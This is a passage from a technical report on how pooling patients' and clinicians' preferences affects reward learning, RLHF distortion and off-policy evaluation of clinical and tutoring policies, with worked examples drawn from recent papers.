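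The pooled ranking also depends on how often each option appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of those shown to raters, the second correctly ranks highest. At 4%, the first overtakes the second because it does better against the third. Collecting more comparisons would not help, since the Borda scores themselves have changed.

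To see how often this could happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards that different groups attach to the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions (20%), showing some answers more often than others could change the ranking of the answers, and for 136 it could change the top answer. The comparisons were simulated and the questions came from opinion polls, so the share could be quite different for medical ratings.

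Some developers collect several raters' choices for each pair and keep only the majority choice. An option's average win rate then becomes the share of alternatives that it beats by a majority. Voting theorists call ranking by this share the Copeland rule. In the table above, L beats both alternatives and returns to first place. Adding H2 no longer affects the result, but the patients' preferences don't affect it either, because the ranking would be the same whether clinicians supplied 51% of the comparisons or all of them.

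### A compromise that pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider two equally large parties with opposite rankings of three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for party 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reward for party 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The raters split evenly on every pair of options, so all three Borda scores are 50% and the fitted model gives all three options the same reward. A small imbalance in the data could then lead the developer to choose X or Z, which leaves one party with nothing. If the ratings were labeled by party, the developer could estimate each party's rewards separately and find that Y gives both of them 1/2.

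All three options have the same average reward, so a developer who cares only about the average has lost nothing so far. But suppose Y's reward rises to 0.9 for both parties. Neither party's order of preference changes, so raters who always choose what they prefer make the same choices. The pooled comparisons still show a three-way tie, although Y now averages 0.9 and the other two still average 0.5.

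Labels would solve only part of this problem. They would show that both parties rank Y in the middle, but not how close X and Y are for a rater who always picks X. Labelled comparisons show this only if raters choose less consistently when the difference is small, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Otherwise the evaluator needs numerical scores.

### Strength of preference

Ignoring how strongly people feel can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an AI assistant that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Showing it produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points,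 but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. A model fitted to numerical scores recovers the average if everyone uses the scale the same way and the respondents are representative. The researchers also point out that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

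Pooled comparisons can rank a compromise too high as well as too low. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1, yet medium summaries have the highest Borda score.

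The same loss occurs when raters have answered different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings. (The second model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.)

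They then tried to correct the problem without using the labels. Their method estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer and scores the answer by the bottom of that range. The range is wide where the raters' choices conflict. One version preferred the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts when answers were scored by their average reward, but for only 13% when they were scored by the bottom of the range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. So some traces of a conflict can survive pooling, although the method does not identify who was on which side.

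### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the average welfare under the best option by the average welfare a method achieves. The worst case of this ratio is the method's distortion. They assume that each person's welfare u from an option lies between 0 and 1, and that each person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them. With β = 5, people pick the better option 99% of the time when it would raise their welfare by 1, and 62% of the time when it would raise it by 0.1.

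If each rater makes only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that just under 20% of people get a welfare of 1 from treatment S and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets nothing from S and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses S. The majority has little at stake, so it chooses S 38% of the time. S therefore wins exactly half of its comparisons with each alternative, and the alternatives also tie with one another. S has an average welfare of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the pooled comparisons can't be used to identify S. With many treatments to choose from, any method would usually pick one of the others and achieve only about 40% of the possible welfare.

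For large β, the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee is about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum by choosing a random mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average. Ranking by Borda score does worse, and its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β².

Developers usually also keep a trained model close to the one they started from. Gölz and colleagues show that, under this constraint, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β if the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine that result for a version of RLHF that limits the size of the learned rewards. They call RLHF a decent way to pursue average welfare.

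These bounds describe worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss with real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison and used these comparisons to train policies that choose which coffee to serve. They then used other people's ratings to calculate the welfare of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and expertise. For the worst-served group, Nash learning without group labels had an average ratio of 1.28, meaning the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more welfare. The ratio was 1.12 for serving the coffees at random and 1.08 for a policy that used group labels.

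The policy that used labels could serve different coffees to different people, so the experiment does not show how much labels would help a hospital that has to choose one policy for everyone. The researchers also picked some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average. Still, training on pooled comparisons raised overall welfare while leaving several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

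### What the raters' identities add

When raters split evenly between two options, a record of who made each choice helps to explain why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices cannot distinguish the three situations in this table:

| Reason for the even split | Two different raters disagree | The same rater disagrees with their earlier choice | Raters choose "no preference" if the form allows it |
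|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater to choose twice distinguishes lasting disagreement from the other two situations, and offering a "no preference" box distinguishes those two from each other. The proof assumes that random variation affects a rater's two choices independently. A rater who remembers the first choice may repeat it, which would make random variation look like a lasting preference.

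Shirali and colleagues study the case where a developer trains a policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a reward model first. They prove that the developer cannot maximise average reward across types of user this way if the data are anonymous. If the data show which pairs of choices came from the same person, the developer can estimate how much rewards vary between people and partly correct the error this variation causes.

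A full correction is possible if every type of user judges every pair, but it discards much of the data. Suppose patients' reward for H is 2 higher than their reward for L, and clinicians' is 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a patient prefers H 88% of the time and a clinician 27%. A patient and a clinician both choose H in 23.7% of cases and both choose L in 8.7%. The ratio of these figures is 2.72. Its natural logarithm is 1, which is exactly the sum of the two differences in reward (2 − 1). Half of that sum is the average difference, 0.5, so the cases of agreement are enough to find it.

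The method discards the other 68% of cases. If patients' reward for H were 4 higher and clinicians' 4 lower, it would discard more than 96%, so it discards the most data when patients and clinicians disagree most. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, every direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore the disagreements.

The researchers tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Reward models trained on anonymous choices ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true average reward 89.6% of the time, and the new method raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. For each pair, the researchers drew new choices from the three types until all three agreed, so the new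 method needed many more judgements than the old one.

Fitting a separate reward model for each type and then averaging the rewards avoids this waste, but it requires training and storing several models. This is usually better for an evaluator, who needs the parties' separate values anyway. Small parties remain a problem, because the precision of a party's estimate depends on how many of its own members respond. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, a group that makes up 5% of raters needs about twice as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

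### When pooling helps

If patients and clinicians differ only through random error, pooling their ratings gives a more precise answer from the same data. If single ratings are typically off by 2 points, as before, the average of 50 patients' ratings is off by about 0.28 points, and adding 100 clinicians' ratings reduces this to 0.16. Pooling comparisons can also work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by average welfare if raters' differences are independent random errors with the same distribution for every option.

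Pooling stops helping once the real gap between the parties is larger than the typical error in measuring it. With 50 patients and 100 clinicians, that error is 2 × √(1/50 + 1/100), or 0.35 points. If the gap is smaller, the pooled average estimates the patients' value with lower expected squared error than the patients' own average does. For policy A in the worked example, the gap is 1.4 points, so pooling would make the estimate worse. With only five patients, the threshold rises to 0.92, still below 1.4.

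The evaluator does not know the real gap in advance, and five patients are too few to measure it well, so failing to find a gap in such a small sample is weak evidence that the parties agree. Methods between full pooling and full separation, such as the one Zhong and colleagues propose, use one party's ratings to help estimate another's without merging the two.

The evaluator should record who rated what, whichever approach she expects to take, since she can always remove the labels later. Each entry needs the rater's party, the episode and treatment, the exact question, and a code that links each person's ratings without naming the person. For comparisons, she should also record which options the rater saw and offer "no preference" as an answer. She can calculate each party's response rate if she keeps a list of the people who were asked but did not respond, and she can use a small sample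 of repeated ratings to estimate how much of the disagreement is random.

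## Estimating each party's rating of an untried policy

Once the ratings are labeled, an evaluator can estimate how patients and clinicians would each rate a policy that nobody has run. This was easy in the worked example because each episode contained one decision and everyone returned the form. In practice, a patient may go through hundreds of decisions before giving a single rating, and some patients never give one.

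### One rating for many decisions

Suppose an episode contains ten choices between L and H, and the patient rates it once at the end. Importance sampling multiplies this rating by the weights of all ten decisions, and the product varies enormously from patient to patient. The estimate would vary less if the patient had given a reward at each step. The third reward can depend only on the first three decisions, so the evaluator could leave the other seven weights out:

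- Whole episode: V = (1/N) Σ (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T) × G
- Step by step: V = (1/N) Σ Σ_t γ^(t−1) × (w₁ × … × w_t) × r_t

Here w_t is the importance weight of decision t, G is the rating of the whole episode, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps and γ is the discount factor. Both formulas give the correct value on average. The weight of each decision made after a reward averages 1 whatever happened before it, so multiplying the reward by that weight adds only noise.

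Suppose each L adds 0.5 to the patient's rating and each H adds 0.9, so ten Ls earn a 5 and ten Hs earn a 9. With 100 episodes recorded under policy A, the typical error in the patients' value of policy B is 7.6 points for the first formula and 2.4 for the second. Both errors are too large for a ten-point scale, but the second formula needs about a tenth as many episodes to reach the same precision.

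Gao and colleagues prove that step-by-step weighting never has the higher variance if the expected rewards are not negative and larger weights tend to go with larger weighted rewards. They expect the second condition to hold when the candidate policy seldom leads patients into bad outcomes.

### Dividing the rating among the steps

Patients do not supply rewards for each step, so Gao and colleagues estimate them from the final rating:

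1. They train a neural network to compress each moment of an episode, including what led up to it, into a short list of numbers. The network has to reconstruct the patient's situation, the programmed rewards and the final rating from these lists. Two moments count as similar if their lists are close.
2. A second network divides each episode's rating into rewards for the individual steps. The discounted rewards should add up to the rating, and similar moments should receive similar rewards.
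3. They put the estimated rewards in place of the programmed ones and apply a standard method of off-policy evaluation.

If errors follow a normal distribution, the second network in effect minimises

(G − Σ_t γ^t × r̂_t)² + C × Σ_t Σ_j (r̂_t − (1 − γ) × G_j)²

where r̂_t is the estimated reward at step t, now counting from zero, and C sets the strength of the penalty. The G_j are the ratings of the episodes that contain the most similar moments. Without the penalty, the problem has many solutions, since a 9 could come from equal rewards throughout or from one large reward at the end. The penalty pulls each reward towards an even share of the ratings that similar moments led to. (In a long episode the discount factors add up to about 1/(1 − γ), which makes (1 − γ) × G_j an even share.) A situation that occurs mostly in episodes rated 9 therefore gets a higher reward than one that occurs mostly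 in episodes rated 5.

Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023) use an earlier, simpler method in *HOPE*. They fit a function that predicts a reward from each observation and action, so that the rewards add up to the final result. They then average the rewards of similar patients, but only at moments when the choice of action makes a large difference.

Dividing the rating can also introduce bias. Step-by-step weighting is valid only if a reward does not depend on later decisions. The second network takes the whole episode and its rating as input, so it may assign part of the penalty for a late complication to an early step. That step's weight then does not reflect how likely the candidate policy is to cause the complication.

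In the last step, the researchers tried four standard methods, including importance sampling with step-by-step weights, fitted Q-evaluation and DICE. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a function to predict the remaining reward if the candidate policy takes over in a given situation. DICE, a family of methods, estimates how much more often the candidate policy would reach each situation and take each action there than happened in the recorded data.

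The fourth method, called doubly robust, starts with a reward model's estimate and corrects it with the importance weights. Suppose a model predicts that patients will give L a 5 and H an 8, but they actually give H a 9. The model alone would put the patients' value of policy B at 6.5. In the record of 100 episodes, the 20 ratings of H are each 1 point above the prediction and have a weight of 2.5, so the correction adds 20 × 2.5 × 1 / 100 = 0.5 and brings the estimate to the correct value of 7.0. The estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the weights are right.

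### Brain stimulation and tutoring

Gao and colleagues tested their method on four people with Parkinson's disease who had brain implants. A policy adjusted the strength of the stimulation every two seconds, for at least 300 steps per session. For each patient, the researchers estimated the human return of six candidate policies from sessions recorded under other policies. They then ran each candidate in the clinic for more than 100 minutes to measure its actual return.

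The programmed reward, which penalised strong stimulation and a brain signal associated with symptoms, would have been a poor substitute for human feedback. The rank correlation between the policies' programmed and human returns was −0.6 for one patient, −0.2 for another and 0.09 for the other two, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

The second test used a tutoring system for a university course in probability and statistics. For each of 12 problems, the system either told students to work alone, gave them hints or showed them the solution. The researchers used records of 1,148 students from four years to estimate the results of four policies that the system used with another 140 students in the fifth year. The "human return" was the students' improvement from a test before the problems to a test after them, adjusted for the first score, and nobody gave any ratings.

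In the table below, the first error in each pair comes from assigning the whole return to the last step, and the second from dividing it among the steps. The errors for brain stimulation are averages over the four patients. Gao and colleagues do not state the unit, so the errors are useful only for comparing methods.

| Method | Stimulation: error | Stimulation: rank correlation | Tutoring: error | Tutoring: rank correlation | Tutoring: regret |
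|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.12 → 0.21 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 1.03 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| DICE | 2.28 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 2.33 → 1.01 | 0.33 → 0.53 | 0.45 → 0.37 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

Dividing the return reduced the average error and improved the average ranking with every method. But an evaluator who has to choose one policy cares most about regret, the gap in value between the best policy and the chosen one, as a share of the best policy's value. In the tutoring experiment, regret improved only with DICE. With the other three methods, the evaluator would have picked a policy whose students improved about 41% less than those under the best policy. The lowest regret, 0.28, came from using the first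 network's prediction of the return without the division. With so few policies, these differences could be due to chance.

A more accurate ranking of policies may not lead to a better choice. An evaluator who swaps the best two of four policies but ranks the others correctly has a rank correlation of 0.8, yet she chooses the second-best policy.

Regret in the brain stimulation experiment was only about 4% to 6%, whether or not the researchers divided the return. Clinicians had screened out policies that worked badly, so many of the rest were about equally good. For one patient, five of the six policies were within 5% of each other. The experiment shows that the method can predict returns more accurately, but it could hardly show whether greater accuracy leads to better choices.

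Patients' satisfaction made up only half of the human return in this experiment. How fast they could open and close a hand counted for 25%, and tremor for the other 25%. Someone chose these weights before the evaluation began. Suppose one policy scores 8 for satisfaction and 4 on both physical measures, while another scores 4 for satisfaction and 8 on both physical measures. Both get a combined score of 6, so an evaluator with accurate estimates of the total still could not tell how patients alone would rank the policies.

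### When an overall verdict is not a sum

Some returns are sums. Gao and colleagues, for example, measured tremor as the share of the session during which the patient had it, so every moment counts equally. Satisfaction may not be a sum, because one frightening minute can spoil an otherwise comfortable session.

A clinician's rating often depends on how decisions combine. Suppose clinicians rate a treatment 6 if the patient gets neither of two drugs, 8 if she gets only one, and 2 if she gets both, because the drugs interact dangerously. If each drug had a fixed reward, each would add 2 points and the combination would get a 10. The evaluator can solve this by treating whether she has already had the first drug as part of her situation at the second step. In principle, any rating can be written as a sum of rewards for each step if the situation includes the full history and the last step receives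 the whole rating. But this brings back the large variance that dividing the rating among steps was meant to reduce.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, make the assumption explicitly. They had a language model read clinicians' discharge summaries and score 25,370 intensive-care stays from 1 to 5. They then fitted a reward for each four-hour step so that stays with higher scores would have higher total rewards.

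These scores fit poorly with a sum of rewards for each step, for two reasons. First, the steps cover at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis, but the summary describes the whole stay, which could last 21 days. A complication on day 10 can therefore lower the estimated reward of an unrelated decision on day 1. Second, the scale gives a 1 to patients who died after rapid or possibly preventable deterioration, and a 2 to those who died after a long and largely irreversible decline. Whether a death was preventable depends on what else the doctors could have done, which is hard to express as a sum of rewards.

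An evaluator can check the assumption by fitting a reward model to some episodes and predicting the ratings of other episodes. The model must not receive the rating as an input, unlike Gao and colleagues' second network, because a model given the rating could match any total. She should run the check separately for each party, since the patients' ratings might behave like sums even if the clinicians' do not.

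### Separate estimates for several parties

Gao and colleagues left conflicting ratings from third parties to future work, and there appears to be no published test of their method with more than one party. The extension itself is fairly simple:

1. Record a separate return for each party, G_patient and G_clinician, for every episode that the party rated.
2. Train one network to describe situations, using all episodes, including those that nobody rated. Have it predict both parties' ratings, so that it keeps the details that matter to either.
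3. Estimate a separate set of per-step rewards for each party. Each set has to add up to that party's own rating.
4. Apply the same off-policy method to each set of rewards.
5. Draw a new sample of patients from the record at random, with replacement, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this many times and keep each pair of party values together.

The evaluator can use the same description of situations for patients and clinicians, because both groups are rating the same events, but should estimate each group's rewards separately. A penalty that pulled the patients' rewards towards the clinicians' would shrink the disagreement the evaluator wants to measure.

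Two moments may have the same shared description, with the same blood pressure and dose in the record, even though the patient was in pain during only one of them. The penalty would then pull the patients' rewards for both moments towards the same level. A symptom diary would help tell the two moments apart.

The pairs in step 5 matter because the same chance events affect both parties' values. When policy A happened to give H to 25 patients out of 100 instead of 20, weighted importance sampling estimated the patients' value of B as 7.29 instead of 7.0. From the same record, it would estimate the clinicians' value as 5.71 instead of 6.0. The two errors cancel in the average, which is still exactly 6.5, but they add in the difference between the parties, which rises from 1.0 to 1.57.

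In this example, estimating each party's value from 100 episodes gives a typical error of about 0.25. An evaluator who treated the two errors as independent would expect an error of 0.18 in the average of the two values and 0.35 in their difference. The correct figures are close to 0 and 0.5, so she would be too cautious about the average and too confident about the size of the disagreement.

To test the extension, researchers would have to run several candidate policies, have both parties rate every episode, and check whether the earlier estimates predicted each party's preference. The candidates would need to differ more than those in the brain stimulation experiment. If the logged policy never used an action that a candidate needs, no such method can supply the missing ratings, and the evaluator has to run a trial or rely on experts' guesses.

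### Missing ratings

Suppose the 80 patients on treatment L disagree after all. Half would give it a 3 and half a 7, so their average is still 5. Only the satisfied half return the form, while all 20 patients on H return theirs and give it a 9. L now appears to deserve a 7:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, if everyone responds | 5.8 | 7.0 | +1.2 |
| Patients, if only satisfied L patients respond | 7.4 | 8.0 | +0.6 |
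| Clinicians | 7.2 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

The patients' preference for B has halved. Under equal weights the policies used to tie, but A now scores 7.3 and B 7.0. Weighting the answers by treatment does not correct this, because the patients who did not answer were on the same treatment as those who did.

The evaluator can first calculate how much the missing ratings could matter. If m is the patients' true average rating of L, the change from A to B is (0.5m + 4.5) − (0.8m + 1.8) = 2.7 − 0.3m. The 40 missing ratings must lie between 1 and 10, so m lies between 4.0 and 8.5, and the change lies between +0.15 and +1.5. Patients as a group therefore prefer B, however the missing patients would have rated L. The evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about why those patients did not respond, but still can't tell whether the patients' gain is as large as the clinicians' loss.

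Follow-up calls can narrow the range. If the evaluator phones a random ten of the 40 patients who did not respond and all ten give L a 3, her best estimate of m is (40 × 7 + 40 × 3) / 80 = 5. She has to assume that all the patients she phones answer and are as frank on the phone as on paper.

When she cannot follow up, she has to rely on the existing record. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, distinguish two situations. In the first, recorded facts fully explain who is missing. For example, older patients may respond less often, but satisfied and dissatisfied patients of the same age are equally likely to respond. Leaving out the missing cases is then safe if the method accounts for those facts. In the second, the chance of responding depends on the missing rating itself, so leaving out those cases can bias the result. The observed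 data alone cannot show which situation applies.

Wang and colleagues correct the second kind of bias by dividing each observation by its probability of being observed. Suppose a quarter of the dissatisfied L patients respond, along with all the satisfied ones. The evaluator has 10 ratings of 3 and 40 ratings of 7, which average 6.2. Counting each 3 four times gives (10 × 4 × 3 + 40 × 7) / 80 = 5. But she has to know what fraction of the dissatisfied patients responded, and the correction fails if none did, because there are no ratings of 3 to multiply.

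In their simulation with 1,000 patients, the uncorrected result was 0.61 too low, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 82% of runs. With the correction, the error was 0.02 and the interval contained the true value in 94% of runs. The uncorrected interval contained the true value more often with 500 patients, in 90% of runs, because adding data made the interval narrower but left it centred on the wrong value. The study concerns patients who drop out for good and have no further data recorded, so it does not directly cover a patient who stays in treatment and skips a form.

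Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) address that case in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies*. They use the patient's next recorded state to fill in a missing reward, and they mention skipped quality-of-life questionnaires as one reason a reward might be missing.

Suppose the hospital records whether each patient later asks to switch treatments. Among L patients who responded, 80% of those who gave it a 3 asked to switch, as did 20% of those who gave it a 7. The evaluator looks for two numbers, one for patients who asked and one for those who did not, that average to the right rating in each group:

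- 0.8 × b_asked + 0.2 × b_not = 3
- 0.2 × b_asked + 0.8 × b_not = 7

The solution is b_asked = 1.67 and b_not = 8.33. Of the 30 patients who did not respond, 24 asked to switch and 6 did not, so their estimated average is (24 × 1.67 + 6 × 8.33) / 30 = 3, which is correct. The evaluator did not have to estimate anyone's probability of responding.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Among patients with the same rating, situation and treatment, those who later ask to switch must be as likely to respond as those who do not. This would fail if a relapse both prompted the request and kept the patient from filling in the form.
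- The later record must be related to the rating.
- Patients with every possible rating must have some chance of responding.
- The later record must be detailed enough. A yes-or-no fact can separate two ratings, but separating ten requires a record with at least ten distinguishable outcomes.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on data from 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They hid between 20% and 80% of the rewards, and at every level their method came closer than the alternatives to the result from the complete data. However, the reward was the change in an organ-failure score that was part of the recorded state, so the next state determined the hidden reward exactly. A laboratory result is a much weaker guide to a patient's satisfaction, so the test does not show how well the method would recover patients' ratings.

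### Using preferences instead of ratings

Some records contain choices between answers rather than scores. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a new language model using lists of another model's answers that people have ranked by preference. A policy's value is the probability that the answer it would list first is also the person's favourite from the list.

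They adapt the usual tools to this definition: a reward model, importance weights and a doubly robust combination of the two. They reduce the variance by assuming that a person's favourite depends on which answers are in the list, but not on their order. The evaluator can then weight each list by how likely each policy is to produce that set of answers in any order. If every list contains all possible answers, the weights are all 1 and add no noise.

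Suppose every rater could compare L and H directly. Policy A puts H first 20% of the time and policy B 50% of the time. Patients, who prefer H, would value A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, while clinicians, who prefer L, would value A at 0.8 and B at 0.5. The parties still disagree about which policy is better, but these values measure only how often each party gets its first choice. They would be the same whether patients preferred H by 4 points or by a tenth of a point.

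The definition also makes policies hard to compare, because each is judged against its own list of answers. A model that offers two equally dangerous answers has the same value, 0.5, as one that offers two equally good answers. To learn which model is better, an evaluator would need raters to compare answers from both.

On a public dataset of 500 questions with seven ranked answers each, weighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two answers, and ordinary importance weights were the least accurate. The study does not separate raters by party, but an evaluator with labelled data could apply weighting by sets to patients' and clinicians' rankings separately.

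In *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure meant to take account of diverse preferences. It has two parts. The first adds up people's feedback on the model's answers, such as votes for helpful reviews. The second is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers and zero when it always gives the same one.

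Entropy measures how varied a policy's actions are, not whether different people like them. In the worked example, policy A has an entropy of 0.50 and policy B has 0.69. Adding these to the tied average of 6.5 gives 7.00 for A and 7.19 for B, so B ranks higher. The difference of 0.19 comes entirely from the entropy, which would be the same if patients and clinicians swapped opinions or if everyone agreed. High entropy is therefore not evidence that a policy serves both patients and clinicians.

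Huang and colleagues also trained models to maximise their measure, with mixed results. For Llama 3 on Amazon film reviews, the estimated value rose from 0.357 to 0.401, but separate scores for helpfulness and relevance fell, from 29.17 to 25.54 and from 57.71 to 48.38 respectively. They describe these lower scores as improvements. Phi-3.5 improved on all three measures.

### When the verdict depends on the reward

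All of these methods take the definition of the reward as given. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how much can depend on that definition. The study compares the drugs physicians chose to prevent blood clots after a stroke with those chosen by AI policies trained on the same kind of records. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The rewards came from a standard disability scale, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), not from anyone's rating of the treatment.

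| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months, with an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability after three months, minus the disability predicted on admission | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, with a penalty for unexpected early deterioration | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
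| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability after one year, minus the disability predicted on admission | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the largest gain is less than a tenth of a point. Yet a researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a highly significant improvement.

Rhee's explanation is that sicker patients received different treatments and also had worse outcomes for reasons unrelated to treatment. The evaluation wrongly included part of this pattern in its estimate of the drugs' effect. A model used each patient's condition on admission to predict disability, and subtracting that prediction removed most of the apparent gain. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in further strokes from any of the treatments it compared.

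The size of the change suggests a problem with the estimates. The predicted disability is fixed before treatment starts, so subtracting it shifts the values of any two policies by the same amount and cannot change the true difference between them. If the estimated difference changes, the method has probably failed to separate the effect of treatment from the effect of being sicker. Part of the change could also come from differences between the policies, because Rhee appears to have trained a new one for each reward. In the three-month comparison, the adjusted reward also dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery, which could have affected the result. The one-year comparison does not have this second problem and shows an even larger drop.

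An evaluator of human ratings can use the same check. She predicts each party's ratings from facts recorded before treatment, subtracts the predictions from the actual ratings, and estimates the change from A to B again. If the patients' preference for B shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2, she should not trust either figure until she knows why. She needs a separate prediction for each party, because severe illness may lower a patient's rating of the treatment without affecting the clinician's.

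Other changes to the reward alter what counts as a good result. No analysis of the records can establish how much worse death is than severe disability, and patients and clinicians may disagree about it. Rhee tried 14 rewards, and the first result in the table, with a p-value of 0.048, would not have been significant after correcting for that many attempts. An evaluator is less likely to choose a reward that happens to favour one policy if each party's definition of a good result is settled before she sees any estimates.

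## When clinicians predict outcomes or ratings on a patient's behalf

If the record contains few or no patients' ratings of a treatment, the evaluator can ask clinicians either "How would this patient rate H?" or "How good is H for this patient?" Suppose they answer the first question with a 7 and the second, as in the worked example, with a 4. Patients give H a 9, so the 7 is a proxy rating that is 2 points too low. The 4 is not an error, because it is the clinicians' own judgement. *Toward mindfulness in quality-of-life research* points out that a doctor may, for instance, judge a patient's symptoms against those of many other patients with the same condition.

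The two questions can be worded very similarly. Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, give an example about pain: one version asks how much pain the patient is in, and the other asks how much pain the patient would say they are in. They also report that EuroQol, which develops the widely used EQ-5D health questionnaire, now supplies only the proxy form that asks for the proxy's own view. An evaluator who wants predictions needs permission to change the wording. An evaluator could also ask both questions side by side, as a British social care questionnaire does. Respondents found this acceptable, according to *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*.

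### How accurate the predictions are

Most of the evidence comes from relatives rather than clinicians, and concerns quality of life or hypothetical treatment choices. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and their proxies completed the same questionnaire. Proxies who gave their own view rated the patient's quality of life 0.53 standard deviations lower than the patient did. Those who answered as they thought the patient would rated it 0.25 standard deviations lower.

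Few studies asked proxies both to predict the patient's answers and to give their own view, so differences between questionnaires could explain part of this result. But the same pattern appeared in the two studies that did. In one, patients' average score was 34.7, while relatives gave 32.1 when predicting the patient's answers and 29.5 when giving their own view, so asking for a prediction halved the gap. Some proxies may also ignore the instruction to predict. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

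Researchers have also asked surrogates to predict whether a patient would want a particular treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, mostly about treatments needed to keep the patient alive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates in this review were right 68% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for those about dementia, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

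When nearly all patients would make the same choice, surrogates can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the exceptions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Only 5 of the 200 patients would have refused it, and surrogates identified just one of them.

Physicians' accuracy in predicting patients' preferences varies widely across studies. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* found that physicians were right in 55% of 518 cases, barely better than chance, about whether patients wanted to know their risk of dying within a year. In a Taiwanese survey, *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, nearly 90% of patients favoured supportive care at the end of life, but only 15.8% of physicians thought their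 patients did. By contrast, physicians in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* predicted the preferences of HIV patients as a group quite well.

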